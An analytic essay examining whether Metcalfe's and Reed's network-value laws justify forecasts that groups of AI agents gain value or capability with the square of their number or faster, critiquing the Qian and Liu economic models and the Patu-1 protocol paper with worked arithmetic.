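# Why Counting Possible Connections Overstates the Value of Networked Intelligence

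## What is being counted: possible connections in a network

A network is a set of members, such as people, telephones or computers, and the links over which they can exchange messages. Many networks become more useful to each member as others join. A telephone is useless to the only person who owns one, but becomes more useful with each additional household that buys a line. Economists call this a network effect. Since about 1980, engineers and investors have tried to express it in formulas that calculate a network's value from its number of members, and some writers on artificial intelligence now apply these formulas to groups of cooperating AI systems.

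A group of n members contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a possible connection between two members. For large n, the number of pairs grows as n squared, so a group ten times as large has about a hundred times as many possible connections. If capability grows in proportion to connections, the larger group also has about a hundred times the capability. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ANet Patu-1*, explicitly apply this reasoning to AI. They take three growth rules that earlier writers proposed for broadcasting, telephony and online communities, and put forward the thesis that "the same ordering governs agent networks". A forecaster who accepts this will expect very large gains from adding AI systems, because going from a thousand systems to a million multiplies the number of pairs by about a million.

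If each of the n members lists all the others, each list has n−1 names, and the lists hold n(n−1) names in total. Every pair appears twice, once on each member's list, so the number of pairs is n(n−1)/2.

| Members | Possible connections | Possible connections per member |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 499.5 |

The square comes from the last column, because a larger group has more members and each member has more potential partners. A newcomer adds 10 possible connections to a group of 10 and 1,000 to a group of 1,000. Some writers skip the halving and count n(n−1), treating a call from Ann to Bob as different from a call from Bob to Ann. This doubles the count, but it still grows roughly as the square of n.

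Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but drawing conclusions about value or capability from it also requires assuming that the average possible connection contributes as much in a large network as in a small one. The computer scientist David Reed is unusually open about this assumption. In *That Sneaky Exponential* (1999), he derives the square by "assuming each potential connection is worth as much as any other", and adds that the worth of a single connection should not depend strongly on how many people have joined.

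### Listeners, pairs and groups

The oldest of the three rules concerns broadcasting. The Television Academy credits it to David Sarnoff, who led the Radio Corporation of America for most of the half-century after 1919. Under this rule, a broadcast network's value is proportional to its number of viewers, n, so doubling the audience doubles the value. Viewers receive what the station sends but do not talk to one another over the network.

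Metcalfe's law applies to networks like the telephone system, in which any member can reach any other. Under the law, a network's value is proportional to the number of possible pairs of members, so it grows with the square of the number of members.

Reed extended the count from pairs to groups of any size. Mailing lists, chat rooms and auction sites let their members form such groups, and Reed proposed that the value of these networks grows with the number of groups their members could form. Each of n people can be either in or out of a group, which gives 2^n possible selections. One of these is empty and n contain a single person, which leaves 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more. Three people can form three pairs and one trio, for a total of four groups. Thirty people can form only 435 pairs but 1,073,741,793 groups, and each person belongs to more than 536 million of those groups. Adding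 a thirty-first member roughly doubles the total number of groups.

### From a sales slide to a law

Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, which links the computers in a building into one local network, and founded 3Com to sell it. He recalled in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (2006) that the law began as a 35mm slide he showed to early customers around 1980. The first Ethernet card he sold at 3Com that year cost $5,000, and the network did little beyond letting people share printers and disks and exchange email. A customer who tried it on a handful of machines might well have concluded it was a waste of money. Metcalfe wanted customers to try networks above a "critical mass", the size at which benefits overtake costs.

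His 2006 account puts this in symbols. If each connection costs C, n of them cost C × n. If the network's value is A × n², where A is a constant for the value per connection, cost and value are equal at n = C/A. Suppose, for illustration, that A is $100. At $5,000 a card, the network pays for itself once it has 50 machines. By 1982 the price had fallen to $1,000, which lowers the threshold to 10 machines.

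The slide's horizontal axis counted devices, not people. Simeon Simeonov, a colleague of Metcalfe's at the venture capital firm Polaris, gave the graph's title as "The Systemic Value of Compatibly Communicating Devices Grows as the Square of Their Number", in a commentary that the blogger mofoghlu excerpted in *Metcalfe's Law* (2008). The technology writer George Gilder later introduced the name "Metcalfe's law" in his article *Metcalf's Law and Legacy*, in the September 1993 issue of *Forbes*. He also counted machines, "whether computers, phones or even cars", and wrote that n of them yield n squared in "potential value".

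Both qualifications were lost as people repeated the law. *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), by Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, proposed a slower-growing rule of n log n and stated Metcalfe's law in the form that had become common, that value is proportional to the square of the number of users. Metcalfe's reply used the same wording. This matters because the slide counted only devices that could work with one another, while a count of users can include people whose devices are incompatible. Metcalfe also wrote in 2006 that the law had never been evaluated numerically, "certainly not by me", and called it a "vision thing" that applied mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass.

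### Connections, value and capability

Forecasts that start from the number of pairs tend to treat possible connections, used connections, value and capability as the same quantity. Each has its own unit, and one can grow while another stays the same.

An office of 100 people has 4,950 possible connections. If each person exchanges messages with ten colleagues in a week, 500 of those connections are used (100 people times ten colleagues, halved because each pair is counted twice). If the office grows to 200 people who each still exchange messages with ten colleagues, the possible connections roughly quadruple to 19,900, while the used connections double to 1,000. The number of people each member of a larger network actually contacts has to be observed, because it can't be calculated from the formula for pairs.

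Value is harder to define. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly concede that the notion is "inevitably somewhat vague", and Metcalfe made a similar admission about both "connected" and "value". Reed defined value as the worth of being able to connect if the need arises. His example is a telephone that can call only 911, the American emergency number. People buy such a phone hoping never to use it, so a possible connection can be worth money even if it is never used. A financial option, such as the right to buy a share at a fixed price, likewise has a price whether or not the holder ever exercises it.

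A network's owner, though, depends on what people pay. Reed noted that payments cannot keep up with square or exponential growth, because members' total money and attention grow only in proportion to their number. On his account, the options open to users can gain value much faster than the company's revenue. Testing a growth rule against revenue therefore measures the network's value to its owner.

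Capability means the tasks that a group can complete to a given standard, within a given time and budget. A network can become more valuable without becoming more capable. An online marketplace with twice as many traders may be worth far more to them and collect far more in fees, even if the traders still cannot work together to solve any engineering problem that was beyond them before. Having more possible connections does not guarantee greater capability either. A surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse have only three possible connections among them, but they can carry out an operation that a thousand accountants, with 499,500 possible connections, cannot.

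### Scaling exponents

Researchers compare rates of growth using a scaling exponent, b, where output is proportional to n^b and n is the number of members. Doubling n multiplies output by 2^b.

| Exponent b | Output when members double | Output per member when members double | Output when members grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 32 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 1,000 |
| 1.15 | × 2.22 | × 1.11 | × 2,800 |
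| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 1,000,000 |

An exponent of 1 means that output grows in proportion to group size. As the group grows, an exponent below 1 means that total output rises but output per member falls, while an exponent above 1 means that both rise. Small differences in the exponent are easy to miss when a group doubles in size, but they compound over a longer range. If a group becomes a thousand times larger, an exponent of 1.15 gives 2.8 times the output that proportional growth would give, and an exponent of 2 gives a thousand times the proportional output.

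The exponent b can be calculated from any two observations by dividing the logarithm of the factor by which output grew by the logarithm of the factor by which membership grew. If a team goes from 10 people to 40 and its output triples, b is log 3 divided by log 4, or about 0.79. This exponent applies only to the quantity measured and the range over which it was measured. In the office example, possible connections have an exponent of about 2 and used connections have an exponent of exactly 1, in the same building and over the same period of growth, so a claim that "the network scales as n squared" is incomplete unless it names the quantity.

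Metcalfe's law is a power law based on the square of the number of members, though popular accounts often call it exponential and Gilder's article referred to the "exponential power" of linked computers. Each doubling of members multiplies the square by four. Reed's rule is strictly exponential and has no fixed b. Going from 10 members to 20 raises the number of possible groups from 1,013 to 1,048,555, about a thousandfold, and the next doubling, to 40 members, raises it about a millionfold.

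### AI agents and how they connect

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that works in steps towards a goal. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, adds the result to its record of events so far, and chooses again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "multi-agent system" for two or more such agents working in a shared environment. By this usage, a model that criticises and revises its own draft is still one agent, because every decision passes through a single loop.

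The topology of a multi-agent system is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and the topology determines how many of these are open. In an independent system, none are open because the agents never exchange messages, and a program merges their ten answers. In a star, which Kim and colleagues call centralised, nine links connect the other agents to an orchestrator that divides the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's Claude Research tool has this shape. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a lead agent that analyses the user's request, plans a strategy and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel. An all-to-all system opens all 45 pairs. Hybrid systems keep the orchestrator and add some direct links among the workers.

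Yuan and colleagues assign a growth rule to each pattern: n for the star, n squared for the all-to-all system, and 2^n for a network whose agents keep regrouping themselves. They expect the n squared rule to hold only up to a point. In their model, which deducts value for coordination and conflict, the value of a single all-to-all system first rises with n and then collapses. The 2^n counts the coalitions permitted by their protocol, the set of rules by which agents form groups and reach decisions. In each round the protocol divides the agents into separate coalitions, so although ten agents could form 1,013 different groups of two or more, at most five of those groups can work at once.

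Their experiment measured something else, the quality of a written protocol for collaboration. They assigned a different academic viewpoint to each of up to ten copies of a cheap model, gpt-4o-mini, asked them to design the protocol, and scored it from 0 to 1 on six weighted attributes. The attribute with the most weight, 0.30, was whether the design lets agents form sub-networks. One gpt-4o-mini agent alone scored 0.30. Copies of a much stronger model, all given the same generic brief, averaged 0.54. The gpt-4o-mini group passed that score at about three agents and reached 1.0 by six. But the researchers had chosen the ten viewpoints so that together they covered all six attributes, which nearly guaranteed that the score would rise as agents were added. One of those viewpoints was the analogy between agent networks and the growth laws of the Internet. The score also rates only the written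 design, which can earn 1.0 before any team has used it to finish a task.

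## The case that value grows with the square of the number of members, or faster

Defenders of square growth start with what a new member adds. When a hundredth household buys a telephone line, it gains 99 households to call, and each of those 99 gains one more. Reed (2001) concludes in *The Law of the Pack* that in such a network "the value of each member keeps rising as the network expands".

If value grows with the square of membership, network operators also have a reason to merge their networks. Separate networks of n and m members are worth n² + m² in total, while a combined network is worth (n + m)², which is 2nm more. Merging two networks of the same size therefore doubles their total value. Reed sees this gain in AT&T's long-distance telephone strategy at the start of the twentieth century and in the growth of the Internet.

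A sceptic once told Reed that most people call only a few numbers. Everybody phones the weather service, and each person has a small circle of friends and family. Those calls are worth as much to a caller in a network of ten thousand as in one of ten million, so their total value grows only in proportion to the number of members, n. Reed agreed, but added a second term for the value of possible connections. If each member gets a value of a from such fixed services, and each possible connection is worth b, the network is worth an + bn². However small b is, the second term exceeds the first once n passes a/b. If a is $100 and b is one cent, the two terms are equal at 10,000 members. At a million members, possible connections account for $10 billion of the $10.1 billion total.

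Reed's answer is good because it holds even though people use very few of their connections. It also makes the square hard to test on a small network. With these figures, the measured scaling exponent would be about 1.09 at around 1,000 members, which looks much like proportional growth, and about 1.91 at 100,000. An exponent near 1 in a small group therefore does not refute Reed, but his sum implies that the exponent rises as the network grows. The sum also assumes that b stays constant while n grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

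He then adds a third term, c × 2^n, for the groups that members could form, and argues that it must eventually dominate even if c is tiny. If c is a trillionth of a dollar, the groups are already worth more than everything else in the network at 53 members. At 100 members they are worth over a quintillion dollars, roughly ten thousand times the world's yearly economic output. A smaller c only delays this, since every ten additional members multiply the term by about a thousand. So c cannot stay constant over a wide range of sizes in any real network.

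Reed's evidence for the third term is historical. People first used the Internet to reach a few expensive shared computers, then to exchange email and files in pairs, and by the early 1990s newsgroups and mailing lists were starting to dominate the traffic. He saw the same shift at America Online, where users' attention moved from news and weather towards chat rooms and multiplayer games. Since members have limited money and attention, he expected group activities to keep taking a larger share of both. These shifts suggest that group activities gained value faster than broadcasts as the networks grew. But they are weak evidence for exponential growth, because they would look the same if the value of groups grew as n² or even n log n.

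### Critical mass

Metcalfe's own argument was mostly about small networks. He first charged $5,000 for an Ethernet card. If each connection is worth $100, as in the earlier illustration, a trial network of 10 machines costs $50,000 and is worth only $10,000, while a network of 100 machines costs $500,000 and is worth $1 million. A customer who judges by the trial will cancel a purchase that would have been worth twice its cost.

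In 2006 Metcalfe defended his law against Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly's n log n rule. He admitted that nobody had tested n² numerically, but pointed out that his critics hadn't estimated A, the value per connection, or fitted any curve to the sizes and values of real networks either. He challenged them to prove their rule on real data and said he would stick with n² in the meantime. Researchers have since tried to fit such curves, notably to Facebook's revenue.

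Metcalfe conceded a larger point in the same reply, suggesting that A might depend on n and decline past some size, because people in very large networks get too much email and too many search results. If A is constant, value grows as n². If A falls in proportion to 1/n, value grows only as n, and if A falls in proportion to (log n)/n, value grows as n log n, as his critics proposed. Once A can vary, the formula V = A × n² fits any growth rate, and the question becomes how the value of the average connection changes with size.

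Metcalfe proposed studying how critical mass changes over time. Moore's law, as he applied it, halves the cost of a connection every two years, so the number of members a network needs to cover its costs halves too. The value per connection was also rising, as the web, online shops and social networks gave people more to connect to. Metcalfe concluded that ever smaller groups would become viable, down to the few readers of a book that would otherwise be out of print. He described his own law as recursive, meaning that each group with a shared interest is itself a network with its own n, cost and critical mass.

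The recursion implies that when people form separate groups of a fixed size, the total value of the groups grows in proportion to the number of people, even though the square holds inside each group. Metcalfe did not discuss this consequence. Suppose a million people form separate interest groups of 100. If each group is worth 100², or 10,000 units, the 10,000 groups are worth 100 million units in total. A single network of a million would be worth a trillion units by the same rule. If another million people join and also form groups of 100, the total only doubles.

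### From networks of users to networks of intelligence

Both men were writing about what a network is worth to its users. Writers who apply the square to artificial intelligence substitute something else for n or for value, and they have done so in different ways.

In an early version, from 2004, an intelligent machine's value is the square of the number of people it serves. The market therefore tends towards monopoly, because two rival machines that each serve half of a population are worth half as much in total as one machine that serves everybody, since 2 × (n/2)² = n²/2. But a machine that serves n people has only n links of its own. The square has to come from pairs among the people, for instance because the machine introduces them to one another or learns from watching them interact. Even then, the rule is about the machine's value, not its capability.

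### A squared multiplier in an economic model

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, use the square to project economic output. Their model, with figures for China, starts from an economy that produces $9.03 trillion a year with human labour and capital alone. Adding AI agents that help the workers raises this to $11.14 trillion in the twentieth year, a gain of about 23%. Qian and Liu then multiply output by a term for network effects among the agents:

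Θ(p) = 1 + η × p²

Here p is the number of AI agents per worker, and η is the fractional increase in output when p = 1.

The square in this equation is an assumption. Qian and Liu cite Metcalfe's law and write that "we assume that the network effect multiplier grows quadratically", so no run of the simulation could have produced a different exponent. They set η to 0.07, a value from a study that fitted Metcalfe's law to the professional network LinkedIn. They apply this coefficient, estimated on a social network of people, to the output of a national economy full of software.

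The multiplier adds very little to output. Qian and Liu start with 149.5 million agents and 770 million workers and add 5 million agents a year, so p rises from 0.19 to about 0.32. They report that network effects add 0.15% to output in the first year and 0.40% in the twentieth. Those results correspond to an η of 0.04, but their stated value is 0.07, which gives about 0.26% and 0.71%. Even 0.71% is only about $0.08 trillion in the twentieth year, while the agents add $2.1 trillion without any network effect. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which describes growth "far exceeding the simple sum of individual contributions".

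In this range, squaring lowers the projection, because the square of a fraction is smaller than the fraction itself. A proportional multiplier, 1 + η × p, would add 2.2% in the twentieth year instead of 0.71%. Once agents outnumber workers, squaring raises the projection. The equation multiplies output by 8 with ten agents per worker, and by 701 with a hundred. Qian and Liu call η the maximum amplification, which is true only while p stays at or below 1. A forecaster who applied the equation to the large teams of agents that one person can now run would project explosive economic growth because of the assumed exponent.

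Qian and Liu get their count of agents by multiplying 230 million Chinese users of generative AI by 65%, the share of survey respondents who said their organisations regularly used it. The result estimates how many people work with AI. It does not show whether any two of their assistants exchange messages, so p² does not measure used connections.

In a follow-up paper, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, Qian and Liu (2025) apply the same multiplier to China and the United States, this time stating that they set η to 0.04. Over twenty years, the gain from network effects rises from 0.31% to 0.87% in the United States and from 0.15% to 0.42% in China. They interpret the widening gap as an advantage for the country where AI spreads first. But they started the United States at 28 agents per 100 workers and China at 19, and made both numbers grow at the same relative rate. The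 American gain therefore stays at about 2.1 times the Chinese one throughout, which is roughly the square of the ratio of 28 to 19, so the comparison restates the starting figures.

### Patu-1 and the 2^n claim

Yuan and colleagues claim that their protocol, Patu-1, makes the value of a network of n AI agents grow as 2^n, which is faster than the square. Each agent starts as a group of one. The groups' representatives each propose a way to divide the task, score one another's proposals, and adopt the one with the highest total. Agents then bid for the sub-tasks that suit them, and a matching program sorts them into balanced groups. The groups work in parallel and put their results into a shared store. The representatives then decide whether to deliver the store's contents or divide the remaining work again, in which case the agents regroup.

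The claim rests on a formula for the value of one group of s agents working on one thing:

v(s) = s^γ × (1 − α)^s − c × s × log s

The exponent γ is greater than 1 and represents synergy, the extra value from complementary agents working together. The fraction α measures how much the task puts the agents in conflict. The last term is the coordination cost. If α is above zero, the factor (1 − α)^s shrinks exponentially, which eventually outweighs the growth of any power of s, so beyond some size a larger group is worth less. If α is zero, v(s) keeps growing for large s. The best arrangement of a large network is then a single group containing everyone rather than several smaller groups, and its value grows as n^γ. The case for Patu-1 therefore depends on α being positive.

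With α positive, the formula leads to a different growth rate from the one Yuan and colleagues claim. Suppose that n agents divide into groups of size s. There are n/s groups, each worth v(s), so in one round the network is worth

(n/s) × v(s) = n × v(s)/s

The value per member, v(s)/s, depends on the size of the groups, not the size of the network. If s* is the group size that maximizes it, the most the network can achieve in a round is n × v(s*)/s*, which is proportional to n. Groups of unequal sizes cannot exceed this total, because no group has a higher value per member than v(s*)/s*.

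For example, if γ is 2, α and c are both 0.1, and logarithms are natural, the best group size is nine, which gives 3.27 units of value per agent.

| Agents | Value in groups of nine | Value in one all-to-all group | Groups of two or more that could form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 502 |
| 90 | 294 | −40 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 900 | 2,940 | −612 | 8.5 × 10^270 |

Dividing the network clearly helps here, since a single group of 900 loses more to coordination than it produces, while a hundred groups of nine do well. Yuan and colleagues are right that a fixed all-to-all design fails at scale under their assumptions. But each tenfold increase in agents raises the value of the divided network only tenfold. The last column isn't used in the calculation, because only a hundred of the 900 agents' possible groups are working at any moment.

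Regrouping after each round does not change the growth rate. Thirty agents can form at most 15 groups of two or more at a time, so working through all 1,073,741,793 possible groups would take at least 71 million rounds. In their own comparison of protocols, Yuan and colleagues give Patu-1 a number of messages proportional to n and a value of about 2^n. If a thousand agents send a few thousand messages, nearly all of the possible groups among them never exchange a message.

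Even coordination may require more computing than the paper's comparison suggests. In the published pseudocode, every agent is its own representative in the first round and scores every proposal, so 1,000 agents produce a million scores. Scoring in parallel keeps the number of rounds constant but doesn't reduce the total computing that must be paid for.

A larger pool offers more choice, and this is the best reason to care about groups that never form. A matching program with 900 agents can put together a better team of nine than one with only 20. The benefit grows slowly, though. If the quality of possible teams follows a bell curve and each team is an independent draw, the best of a thousand lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Multiplying the options by a thousand therefore increases the best team's lead over the average by only about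 half. If there is any limit to how good a team of a given size can be, the value of the whole network cannot grow faster than in proportion to the number of members in the long run.

Value could grow as 2^n if overlapping groups took none of their members' time. Reed's mailing lists come close, since a person can belong to dozens and read almost none of them, and Reed was counting options rather than work. An agent that does something in each of its groups, however, needs time for each one. At one second per group, an agent in a network of thirty would need 17 years to go once through its 536 million possible groups. Unlike a person, an agent can be copied, so an operator could run a separate copy for every group. But the number of running copies, and with it the computing bill, would grow even faster than the number of groups. The value per copy would therefore not grow exponentially.

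The experiment could not have tested any of this, because its score rates only written designs. Yuan and colleagues derived the scoring criteria from their theory of connection value, so a high score shows that a design agrees with that theory. Designs earn the largest share of marks for group-forming sub-networks, which produce 2^n growth in value according to the theory. They also earn marks for adaptive division of the task, self-organisation, a constant number of rounds, a rule for stopping and the absence of bottlenecks. Measuring growth in value would require teams of different sizes to carry out the same tasks under the protocol.

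Yuan and colleagues called the stronger model, gpt-5.6, five times with its generic brief, and each time it designed a tree with a central coordinator. Its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.66 and showed no trend with the number of copies, while the scores of the cheaper agents, which had different viewpoints, rose above them. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can produce the same idea each time, and different briefs can draw out ideas that a stronger model with one brief leaves out.

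It is unclear how much of this gain comes from connecting the agents, because the two groups differed in both model and brief. The comparison has no gpt-5.6 group with the ten viewpoints and no single agent that reads all ten in one prompt. If the single agent also scored 1.0, the viewpoints would explain the whole gain. The scores fit attribute coverage better than connection counts. From one agent to six, the score rose from 0.30 to 1.0, which gives an exponent of about 0.67, less than proportional growth. From six agents to ten, the number of pairs rose from 15 to 45 and the number of possible groups from 57 to 1,013, but the score could not rise further because six agents had already covered all six attributes.

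### How common the inference is

Forecasts that derive AI's output or capability from a count of connections appear to be rare. The clear examples from 2025 and 2026 are the two papers by Qian and Liu and the one by Yuan and colleagues. Many more writers hold that networks of agents will be very important, or that intelligence grows out of social organisation, but neither view implies a particular rate of growth.

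In *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols*, a typical example, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compare the lack of a shared standard for AI agents to the fragmented early Internet, and they expect a common protocol to create "a connected network of intelligence". They give no formula for how the value of that network would grow. When they discuss how to evaluate protocols, they treat additional links as a burden, because a full mesh of 1,000 agents has to authenticate and track tasks on every connection.

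Some forecasts of enormous swarms also don't rely on connection counts. In *AI Superorganisms*, Vanzyl (2025) predicted that swarms of up to millions of agents would overtake humanity in influence by early 2027. The prediction depends on the agents finding good ways to organise themselves by trial and error, and Vanzyl expected 99.9% of such swarms to fail. That expectation is incompatible with measuring a swarm's value by counting pairs, because a failed swarm of a million agents has as many possible connections as a successful one.

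The more prominent argument in late 2026 concerns agents working in parallel. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) criticises models in which large numbers of parallel agents speed up AI research until it becomes self-sustaining. He argues that adding agents helps a lot with speed but much less with harder problems. The dispute is about the number of agents running in parallel and how quickly the benefit of adding another shrinks.

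## The case that most possible connections are worth little

The benefit of adding connections can shrink as well. Over any given period, the value that a network's members get from contacting one another is the product of three factors:

V = n(n−1)/2 × u × w

By definition, a network's value over a period is the number of possible connections, times the share of them that members use (u), times the average value of a used connection (w). Metcalfe's law adds the claim that u × w stays constant as the number of members, n, grows. *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (Odlyzko and Tilly, 2005) argues that n² significantly overestimates a network's value, which implies that u × w falls as n grows.

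A connection can be worth having even if nobody uses it, as Reed would argue, like the phone that only calls 911. Its value is roughly the chance of needing the call times what the call would then be worth. Suppose that over a lifetime each person calls a thousand people they could not have foreseen calling, such as plumbers, doctors and strangers who found a lost wallet. In a network of a million, the average member has a one in a thousand chance of getting one of those calls from a given person, and in a network of a billion the chance falls to one in a million. For the value per possible connection to stay constant, as Reed assumes, people in the larger network would have to make a thousand times as many unforeseen calls, or each call would have to be worth a thousand times as much.

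### Limited attention

Suppose that each member can keep up with k others, however many people join. The members then use nk/2 connections in total, which grows only in proportion to n. With k = 10, the share of possible connections in use falls quickly:

| Members | Possible connections | Used connections | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5,000 | 1% |
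| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 5 million | 0.001% |

Value could still grow with the square of the network's size if w rose as fast as u fell. The average used connection would have to become a thousand times as valuable between the last two rows. A larger network lets people find better partners, but the gain from choosing among more candidates is usually far smaller.

The best-known estimate of k for people is Dunbar's number. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships. In a group of 100, everyone can therefore keep up with everyone else, and used connections can grow with the square of the group's size, as possible connections do. If everyone in a country of 10 million maintained 150 relationships within it, they would use 750 million connections, about 0.0015% of the possible ones. A growth rate measured in a small group may therefore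 not hold in a large one.

AI agents have a similar limit. A language model can read only a certain number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, called its context window. If the window holds a million tokens and each colleague sends a 1,000-token report, an agent can take in at most 1,000 reports, and fewer if it needs room for its own work. Its operator may also set a token budget, a cap on the total it reads and writes, which can run out before the window is full. Longer windows and bigger budgets raise k, but the number of used connections keeps growing as the square of the number of agents only if k rises in proportion to the number of agents. An agent could instead read one summary of everybody's reports and benefit from the whole team's work through a single link to the summary's author.

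### Unequal partners

Even with unlimited time, people would not value all their possible partners equally. *Confronting the Limits of Networks*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that the average American telephone subscriber would gain very little if everyone in China and India got telephones overnight.

Odlyzko and Tilly's n log n rule takes this inequality into account. It borrows from Zipf's law, a pattern in language: the second most common word in a long text appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* applies the pattern to an email inbox. The person who writes most often has a value of 1, the next person 1/2, and the person ranked k has a value of 1/k. In a network of n members, each member's partners are then worth

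1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1) ≈ ln n + 0.58

where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by n members gives a total of about n ln n for large n. Using another base for the logarithm only multiplies every total by the same constant, so the rule is usually written n log n.

In a network of 1,000, each member's partners are worth about 7.5 units in total, and the ten most valuable account for 2.9 of them. In a network of a million, the total is about 14.4, so adding 999,000 people nearly doubles the value to each member.

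Under this rule, the scaling exponent is about 1 + 1/ln n, which falls from 1.14 at 1,000 members to 1.09 at 100,000. With the figures used earlier, the exponent for Reed's sum of a proportional and a square term rises from 1.09 to 1.91 over the same range. In principle, observing whether the exponent rises or falls as a network grows can therefore distinguish the two views, even where both give an exponent close to 1.

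It is much harder to tell n log n from simple proportional growth. When a network grows from about one million members to two million, its value rises by 110% under n log n and by 100% under the proportional rule. Odlyzko (2005), in *Content is not king*, suggested that this small gap had helped people to go on believing that professionally made content mattered more than contact between users. He thought connectivity was more valuable. By his figures, a megabyte cost $3,000 when sent as text messages and $0.0001 when delivered by cable television. A few words from the right person can be worth a great deal even if most possible connections are worth almost nothing.

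The weak point of the derivation is the assumption that the partner ranked k is worth 1/k. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly assume that an inbox follows Zipf's law, and they measure value by the number of messages. By that measure, a daily newsletter is worth more than a yearly letter from a doctor. The research group GroupLens wrote more cautiously that partners' value "probably falls off like a power law function", and concluded that n log n follows. That is true only if the power is exactly 1. If the partner ranked k is worth 1/√k, each member's sum grows as the square root of n and the total as n^1.5. If that partner is worth 1/k², each member's sum never exceeds 1.65, however many people join, and the total grows only in proportion to n.

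| Value of the partner ranked k | Growth of total value | Increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| the same for every k | n² | about 1,000,000 times |
| 1/√k | n^1.5 | about 32,000 times |
| 1/k | n log n | about 2,000 times |
| 1/k² | n | about 1,000 times |

Cutting off the list has the same effect as a steeper decline. If somebody spends ten hours a month talking to their favourite person, the 1/k rule gives the millionth person on the list less than a twentieth of a second, which is too short for a conversation. If contact stops at, say, the thousandth person, the value each member gets stops growing there too, and the network's value then grows in proportion to n.

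Odlyzko and Tilly also argued that contacts lose value with distance. Geographers estimate the traffic between two towns with gravity models, which multiply the populations together and divide by some power of the distance between them. For people spread evenly over a plain, the k-th nearest person lives at a distance proportional to √k. If the value of a contact falls with the square of distance, that person's value is proportional to 1/k, and the network's total value again grows as n log n. If value falls in simple proportion to distance, that person's value is proportional to 1/√k, and the total grows as n^1.5. The argument therefore supports growth slower than n², but the rate depends on how quickly value falls with distance. It also applies only to networks that grow outwards. A telephone company that signs up more households in the same town gives every subscriber more contacts at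 every distance, so the total value still grows as n².

### Mergers and refusals to connect

The gain from merging two networks depends heavily on which rule is used. Suppose each network has 2^20 (1,048,576) members. Under n log n, with logarithms to base 2, each is worth 20 × 2^20 units, so their total value before merging is 20 × 2^21. The merged network has 2^21 members and is worth 21 × 2^21, which is 5% more. Under the square rule, merging adds 100%. If members have a fixed number of useful contacts and already have them all, merging adds nothing.

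This difference matters for regulation because a regulator who expects a 100% gain from connecting two networks will accept far higher costs to force the connection than one who expects 5%. Yoo (2015) observed in *Moore's Law, Metcalfe's Law, and Optimal Interoperability* that a belief in the inherent value of larger networks entails "a natural hostility towards anything that tends to balkanize or fragment the network".

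In passages reproduced in the blog post *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006), Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly argue that if a network's value grew with the square of its size, networks that use the same technology would have overwhelming incentives to merge, yet many resisted connecting for a long time. In American telephony, for example, independent companies began building rival systems when Bell's telephone patents expired in 1893, and they had only limited connections with Bell until about 1913. The dissertation *The Telephone War* traces this competition from 1894 to 1920.

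Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly also observe that if a network's value grows as the square of its membership, connecting networks of n and m members gives each the same gain, n × m, because each of n members gains m partners and each of m members gains n. The companies that run the networks should then be equally keen to connect, whatever their sizes. In practice, they write, only companies of roughly equal size are eager, and a larger one demands compensation from a smaller one.

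In *Mergers in Network Industries* (2003), the economist Sean Ennis worked out when such payments should arise. In his model, each member of a network with n users gets value v(n), and the company that runs the network can charge for all of it. Each company's gain from connecting is its number of members times the increase in v. The two companies bargain and split the total gain equally, so the one that gains more pays the other half the difference. If each additional user adds as much to v as the last, both companies gain the same and neither pays. If each adds less, the smaller network gains more and pays.

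For example, if v(n) is ln n, as under the n log n rule, connecting a network of 1,000 members to one of a million gives the small network a total gain of about 6,900 units and the large one about 1,000. The small network then pays the large one about 2,950 units to equalize their gains. Ennis reports that the Internet's biggest carriers generally exchanged traffic for free but charged smaller networks, as this model predicts. He also found that, under diminishing value, small networks do better by joining together and connecting through an intermediary. This fits the way small providers bought service from medium-sized ones, which in turn bought from the largest.

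Ennis's result depends on the curve of v(n) bending downwards, not on its exact shape. A logarithm gives this pattern of payments, but so does a value that stops growing after a thousand contacts. The payments are therefore evidence that additional users are worth less and less, but they give no particular support to n log n.

They are not conclusive evidence against the square either, because Ennis assumes that customers never switch networks. When customers can switch, a company cares about what each of them gains by choosing it over its rival. Under the square, two networks that connect have equal total gains, but their gains per customer can differ greatly. If a network of a million connects to one of 1,000, each member of the large network gains 1,000 partners, an increase of 0.1%, while each member of the small network gains a million, a thousandfold increase. Both companies then offer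 access to the same 1,001,000 people, and the large one has lost its main selling point. If it refuses to connect, the small network's customers may switch to it and pay it their fees, so even a company that believed in Metcalfe's law could have good reason to refuse.

A US Department of Justice speech on the merger of the telecommunications companies MCI and WorldCom describes a related motive. A larger firm loses less than its rivals when networks become less compatible, so it may worsen their access to its customers to take over the market. Refusals to connect are therefore weak evidence about how value grows, because we would expect a dominant company to refuse under either rule.

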